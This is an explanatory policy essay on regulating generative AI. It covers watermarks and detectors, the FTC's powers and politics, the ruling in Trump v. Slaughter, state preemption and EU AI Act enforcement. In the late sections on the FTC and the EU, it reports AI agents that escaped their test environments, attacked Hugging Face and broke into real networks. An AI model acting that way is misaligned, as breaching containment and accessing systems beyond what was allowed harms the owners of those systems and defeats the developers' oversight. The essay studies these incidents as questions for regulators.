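### Watermarks, detectors and less human voices

At a White House meeting in May 2023, technology executives discussed laws that would let people know when they are talking to an AI. Barrett and Hendrix say companies needn't wait for a law to label AI output. They recommend watermarking, better detection tools, and output that sounds less human.

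A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common method, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the words that come from the favoured halves. Ordinary text of 200 words contains about 100 of them, give or take seven. If the model favours them 70% of the time, the count rises to about 140, which almost never happens by chance. In a post of 20 words, the count is about 14 instead of 10, a difference that chance could easily explain. Paraphrasing weakens the watermark even in longer texts.

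Images and audio can carry a hidden pattern in their content or a signed record of origin attached to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Barrett and Hendrix mention with approval, sets a standard for these signed records. A screenshot of an image does not keep the signed record, but a hidden pattern is more likely to survive.

Detection without a watermark is much less reliable. In early 2023 OpenAI offered a free classifier that identified only 26% of AI-written text. Barrett and Hendrix give this figure but omit the tool's false alarms, which OpenAI put at 9% of human-written text. If a teacher checked 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI, the tool would catch about five of those and wrongly flag about seven of the others, so most of the flagged essays would be students' own work. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

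The idea of less human-sounding output came from the FTC's Business Blog, which suggested that companies ask whether a tool "really needs to emulate humans". Listeners can notice a robotic voice without the software they would need to detect a watermark. In customer service, such a voice would prevent some accidental confusion with little downside. But many people use chatbots to write letters that sound like a person wrote them, and a fraudster would pick a different tool.

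In their 2024 election report, Barrett and colleagues added ways for companies to work together. They wanted every firm that hosts users' content to adopt common labelling standards, and camera and phone makers to design devices that record a picture's origin when it is taken. They also proposed a clearinghouse for deceptive AI content, modelled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist material. Once one platform had identified a fake, the others could find copies of it.

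Such a clearinghouse would help even when a fake carries no watermark, because it depends on somebody recognising the fake, not on the maker's honesty. The comparison with terrorism is imperfect, though, because companies can often agree that a beheading video should come down but would argue much longer about whether a fabricated speech is deception or satire.

### People who don't want a label

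Barrett and Hendrix concede that detection is a "cat-and-mouse game". A person who runs an open model on a private computer is harder to deal with, because they can switch off or remove the code that adds the watermark. Mozilla estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind the closed ones, so a propagandist gives up little by using one. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that content is genuine, and labels could do harm if people came to trust anything unlabelled. Records of origin for genuine photographs avoid part of this problem, because a news organisation has a reason to keep them.

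Labelling also has a simpler weakness, because people can mislead viewers without removing a watermark. A political campaign can publish an AI-made video under its own name without a notice, and a hidden mark in the file doesn't help viewers who can't see it. Barrett and Hendrix place the duty to label on the companies that make AI systems, but in such a case it would have to fall on the people who use them.

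### Marking rules in Washington and Brussels

The White House pledge on marking follows the same approach. The companies promised to develop watermarks or records of origin for audio and visual content that identify the service or model but not the user. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the pledge excludes content that people can easily tell from reality, including the default voices of AI assistants. It also doesn't cover text, although Barrett and Hendrix wrote mainly about systems that produce text.

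Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-made text, images, audio and video. They must also design chatbots to inform users that they are dealing with AI. Anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake, meaning realistic fake footage or audio, must disclose that it is artificial. Those who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must do the same, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign that showed EU voters a deepfake video of an opponent would have to disclose that it was artificial, whether or not the software's provider had marked it.

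These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A voluntary code explains how to comply by combining several layers of marking, including digitally signed records, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the providers that have signed.

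The companies have also begun to share tools. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) names OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among Google's partners on its digital watermark, SynthID. A shared watermark makes checking easier because one detector can recognise content from several companies.

Meta signed the code but warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", as PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* reports. The warning is self-interested but reasonable, and it applies to the 2024 recommendation to label all AI-generated content. If half of what people read carries the same label, they will stop noticing it. Article 50 largely avoids this by requiring machine-readable marks on nearly all AI-generated content but visible notices only where a reader or viewer is most likely to be misled.

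## Enforcing existing law and creating stronger public oversight

Barrett and Hendrix want oversight to arrive in stages. Companies should regulate themselves at once, since they can do that without waiting for anyone. Government agencies should then apply existing laws, and Congress should add new powers after that. They expected the last stage to be slow because many Republicans opposed any new federal regulation, and some might not want to give President Biden a major bill before the 2024 election. They therefore asked lawmakers to prepare for a better political climate.

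### Whether companies will regulate themselves

In May 2023 the industry was asking for regulation. Altman suggested to senators that the government should license powerful models. Brad Smith of Microsoft explained that under such a system, a company would notify the government when it started testing, share the results, and keep monitoring and reporting problems after it got its licence.

Barrett and Hendrix distrusted AI companies' requests for regulation. All the leading companies said they would keep developing and releasing products even without regulation, and Barrett and Hendrix attributed this to the pursuit of profit. They also thought that companies often support regulation they don't expect to happen, because it deflects demands that they regulate themselves.

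The paper cites Meta as an example. The company campaigned for years for social media regulation, saying that a democratically accountable government should make the hard decisions about harmful posts. But the First Amendment bars the government from making those decisions, so Meta was asking for something it could not get. Meanwhile, its lobbyists quietly opposed measures that Congress could have passed, including tougher antitrust rules and limits on the platforms' immunity from lawsuits over what users post.

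Barrett and Hendrix predicted that AI companies' support for regulation might also waver once there were specific proposals. It did in California in 2024, when OpenAI opposed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models follow safety plans. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

The argument about profit also counts against self-regulation, the first stage of Barrett and Hendrix's own plan. A company that won't delay a product it considers dangerous enough to need a licence is unlikely to delay it because two researchers ask. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, but it was voluntary. The argument about Meta fits their plan better, since a company that uses future laws as an excuse should have to explain what it is doing now. It therefore makes sense to demand self-regulation and to use it to test companies' sincerity,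 but it can't be the main protection.

### What existing law can reach

The recommendation to enforce existing law has been the least controversial of the nine. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* quotes her remark with approval. Sayyed (2026) took the same view in comments for TechFreedom, a think tank that is usually wary of regulation.

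The FTC's main tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. To prove deception, the agency must show that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. Unfairness doesn't require a false claim. According to Tech Policy Press' *With Congress Failing to Act, the FTC Must Protect Kids*, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

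The legal ban on deceptive practices works well against exaggerated marketing. The FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a substitute for a human lawyer, and against IntelliVision over claims about the accuracy of its facial recognition software. It also acted against Workado, which said its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, when the FTC put the figure at 53% for general text.

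A company can avoid this rule by promising less. If a chatbot invents a court case after its maker has warned users that it makes mistakes, there may be no deception, even if the error causes harm. The FTC could allege unfairness instead, but that is harder to prove and depends heavily on who runs the agency. Under Khan, the FTC reached a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, dissented, arguing that a tool with many uses does not cause substantial injury merely because people could misuse it. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC* that Ferguson, as chairman, had the order cancelled by the end of 2025, although the law had not changed.

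Ferguson took a harder line after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, over their control of agents and handling of consumer data. Ferguson says an agent's independence does not excuse its maker, and compares the agent to a tool that does what someone told it to do. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In June 2026, it was using this power to study companion chatbots, and Ferguson said lawmakers needed evidence beyond anecdotes (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

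Barrett and Hendrix want prosecutors to use criminal law against people who commit cyberattacks with AI, and it suits such cases well. But the main US hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, as Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026. An engineer who gives an agent a simulated hacking exercise does not intend it to break into a real company. If the agent does so anyway, prosecutors may have no one to charge.

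The FTC also enforces Section 5 mostly after a violation has occurred. The law doesn't let the agency demand test results before every release, and the agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact listed more than 80 actions federal agencies could take on AI under existing statutes, but still concluded that new legislation would be necessary. Those actions became harder to carry out in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

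### A branch of the FTC or a separate agency

Barrett had already developed some proposals for stronger public oversight of social media. *Enhancing the FTC's Consumer Protection Authority to Regulate Social Media Companies* (Barrett and Warnke, 2022) proposed that Congress direct the FTC to oversee the industry and give it the staff and money to do so. To regulate platforms without letting the government decide what people may say, Barrett and Warnke proposed a standard of "procedurally adequate" content moderation. The FTC could require a platform to have a working system for carrying out its own rules, but could not order it to remove or restore a post. A site that banned harassment might, for example, need a usable way to report it and enough moderators to read the reports. Barrett and Warnke also wanted platforms to disclose how their algorithms work.

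Generative AI prompted Barrett and Hendrix to consider broader oversight, through either a new digital branch within the FTC or a separate agency. They cited two proposals for a separate agency. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a Digital Platform Commission to protect consumers and promote competition. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution proposed an agency to cover social media, search, online marketplaces, app stores and advertising technology. Barrett and Hendrix liked the breadth of MacCarthy's plan because Google and Microsoft work in several of these businesses at once. They would also cover companies that provide general-purpose AI, but would make the regulator a branch of the FTC.

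A new branch of the FTC could start sooner than a new agency, since the FTC already has investigators and a century of case law. A new agency could hire for technical skill and work under a statute written for the purpose, but would spend its first years getting organised. Congress has so far created neither. In 2022 and again in 2023, Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill to create a new agency, but it did not pass either time.

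The bigger omission is that Barrett and Hendrix do not say whether the regulator could refuse permission to release a model. They say it could "wield the authority to oversee large language models", an authority Altman had embraced. None of their five requests to government explicitly includes a legal duty to test models before release. Their most demanding rule, that a model stay in the laboratory until it is proven safe, therefore depends on voluntary compliance by the companies whose motives they distrust.

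This vagueness makes it hard to judge the objection that a new regulator would slow innovation. Ferguson has argued that the country should give the AI industry "the space to realize its full potential". In September 2026 he still thought it was too early for new laws. He wanted to see first whether product liability and consumer protection law were enough, and warned against listening only to established companies about how to regulate them. That warning has some force against licensing, which delays every release and which a large company can bear more easily than a start-up, but little against giving the FTC more engineers or requiring a handful of leading developers to publish their tests.

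### When the president controls the regulator

A stronger agency can also be used for purposes its designers never intended. Barrett and Hendrix did not discuss this possibility, but events have made it the most serious objection to their plan.

The FTC normally has five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect them from dismissal except for misconduct or neglect of duty. President Trump nevertheless fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 (BBC, *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*). One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruled the 1935 decision and held the protection unconstitutional (Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners*,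 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts pointed to the breadth of the agency's work, which covers about 80 statutes (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

The law firm Weil notes that the White House already had a lot of influence over the FTC, so the effect of the ruling depends on how future presidents use it. But the court's reasoning would probably apply to Bennet's commission too, so moving AI oversight from the FTC to a separate agency would not make it independent of the White House.

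Two days after the ruling, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which shows how a president's priorities can affect consumer protection law. It assumes that consumers expect truthful, accurate answers from AI, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may be deceiving them. One example is training a model to correct what its developer believes are "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations don't count as deception, but false claims about how often they happen may. The two remaining commissioners both voted to seek public comment (FTC, 2026).

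Suppose a developer adjusts a hiring model so that it stops preferring white men. Barrett and Hendrix would want the developer to do this and to disclose how. Under the FTC's theory, the adjustment could deceive an employer that expected the model to choose the applicants most like those it had hired before. The developer could avoid liability by explaining the adjustment, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that a sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough. A company that followed the 2023 advice on disclosure would be in a fairly good position, unlike one that reduced bias without saying so.

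Sayyed supports part of the proposal because a false claim about what a product does is deceptive whether or not the product uses AI. It is harder to decide which adjustments are distortions. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) add in *Comments of Free Press* that civil rights laws have long required businesses to correct discriminatory results, including unintended ones, and that the FTC is punishing a viewpoint. Their objection is persuasive for contested questions of history or fairness, which have no agreed answer against which to judge accuracy.

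The FTC made this proposal under its existing powers, so refusing to strengthen the agency would not remove the danger. The danger depends largely on how precisely Congress writes the law, because a duty to publish specified test results gives a president less discretion than a general ban on deception.

Even under the center's procedural standard, a regulator could favour one side by choosing which broken promises to pursue. Reason reported that the FTC, in an inquiry into alleged censorship by technology platforms, asked for examples of companies departing from their own moderation policies and suggested that such departures might be illegal. Barrett and Warnke had proposed a similar approach, holding platforms to their own rules, as a way to keep government out of content. ICLE, a law and economics research center, told the FTC that the First Amendment protects moderation decisions from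 official attempts to rebalance them.

### The fight over state law

Barrett and Hendrix wanted state officials to enforce the law alongside federal ones, which would offer some protection if a president used the FTC for other purposes. The Trump administration has tried to narrow the states' role. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December Trump signed an executive order telling the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

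The main target was Colorado's AI Act, which made companies responsible for avoiding discriminatory results. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the original rules before the FTC made its proposal. The FTC also objects to the revised law, because a developer might still be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate. The agency says that steering a system may be deceptive even if the company does it to comply with state law, according to the text reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

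The FTC Act does not expressly override state AI laws. The FTC relies instead on implied preemption, under which a state law gives way where it conflicts with a federal one. Arnold & Porter considers this open to challenge because a company can often obey a state rule on discrimination and tell its customers that it does. Only a court ruling or an act of Congress, not a policy statement, can settle the question. Until then, states may require companies to make adjustments that the FTC views with suspicion.

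### Privacy law and public computing

Supporters of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), the bill that Barrett and Hendrix wanted Congress to revive, also disagreed about state law. The bill would have required companies to collect as little personal data as possible and let people see, correct and delete their data. A House committee approved it overwhelmingly in July 2022. California Democrats then objected that it would override their state's stronger law, while industry lobbyists and some Republicans wanted a weaker national standard. The bill lapsed in January 2023, and a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in 2024.

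For LLMs, the limit on collecting personal data matters more than the right to delete it. Removing someone's address from a dataset does not remove it from a model that has already learned it, and retraining the model is expensive. A rule that keeps the address out of the training data avoids the problem.

The request for public computing has made more progress. Barrett and Hendrix argued that universities and government can't study LLMs properly without computing power on the scale companies have, and that companies were unlikely to fund enough research on interpretability and bias themselves. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models contributed by agencies and companies. A bill to make it permanent lapsed at the end of that year, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The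 pilot helps academics run their own experiments but doesn't give them the right to examine companies' private models.

### Promises in Washington, fines in Brussels

When the White House announced the voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023, Barrett said they "are not enforceable". He called on Congress and the White House to promptly write legislation requiring transparency, privacy protections and more research on the risks of generative AI, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*. He did not mention testing before release or a new regulator in that statement.

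Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023), in *Noteworthy*, called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules. Fist noted that the seven companies included most of those able to build the most advanced models, but he wanted them to have a way to prove they had kept their word. Scharre saw a "gaping hole" in the promise to release model weights only when intended, because a deliberate release can also be dangerous. An uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 appeared online within a day of the model's release.

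Nonnecke (2023) argued in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* that AI companies' voluntary pledges would produce records the FTC could use as evidence, and that voluntary disclosure would avoid a constitutional fight. A federal court had struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political advertisements because it compelled speech. A law forcing AI companies to open their data, as Barrett and Hendrix wanted, would risk the same objection.

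Barrett is right about the pledges themselves, but a company that publicly promises something and does otherwise may be deceiving consumers under Section 5. Zweifel-Keegan says the FTC could use this rule to enforce the newer safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September 2026. This would work better for a promise that someone can check, such as publishing a report for each new model, than for a promise to "prioritize" research, which is almost impossible to break.

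In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested how far companies had complied. They turned the eight pledges into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to what 16 companies had disclosed, the first seven to sign and nine that joined later. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some low scores may reflect a lack of disclosure, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public. But outsiders can't tell a company that protects its weights secretly from one that doesn't protect them, a problem Fist had identified two years earlier.

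The EU has much stronger enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. A company might accept such a fine to keep selling a very profitable product, but losing access to the European market would be harder to accept.

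The first big test of enforcement may come from the agents that escaped their test environments. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. It had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" that some lawyers argue the AI Act doesn't cover such tests at all.

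The lawyers' argument relies on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real computers. However, the Act uses that phrase for trials deliberately run outside a laboratory or simulation, and these tests were supposed to stay inside one. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because the systemic risks it covers include those that arise during development. The Commission would also have a stronger case if the model being tested was already on sale. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Commission might have to wait for a product launch before acting on an agent that had already broken into someone else's network, even though it could fine a company for a badly documented chatbot.
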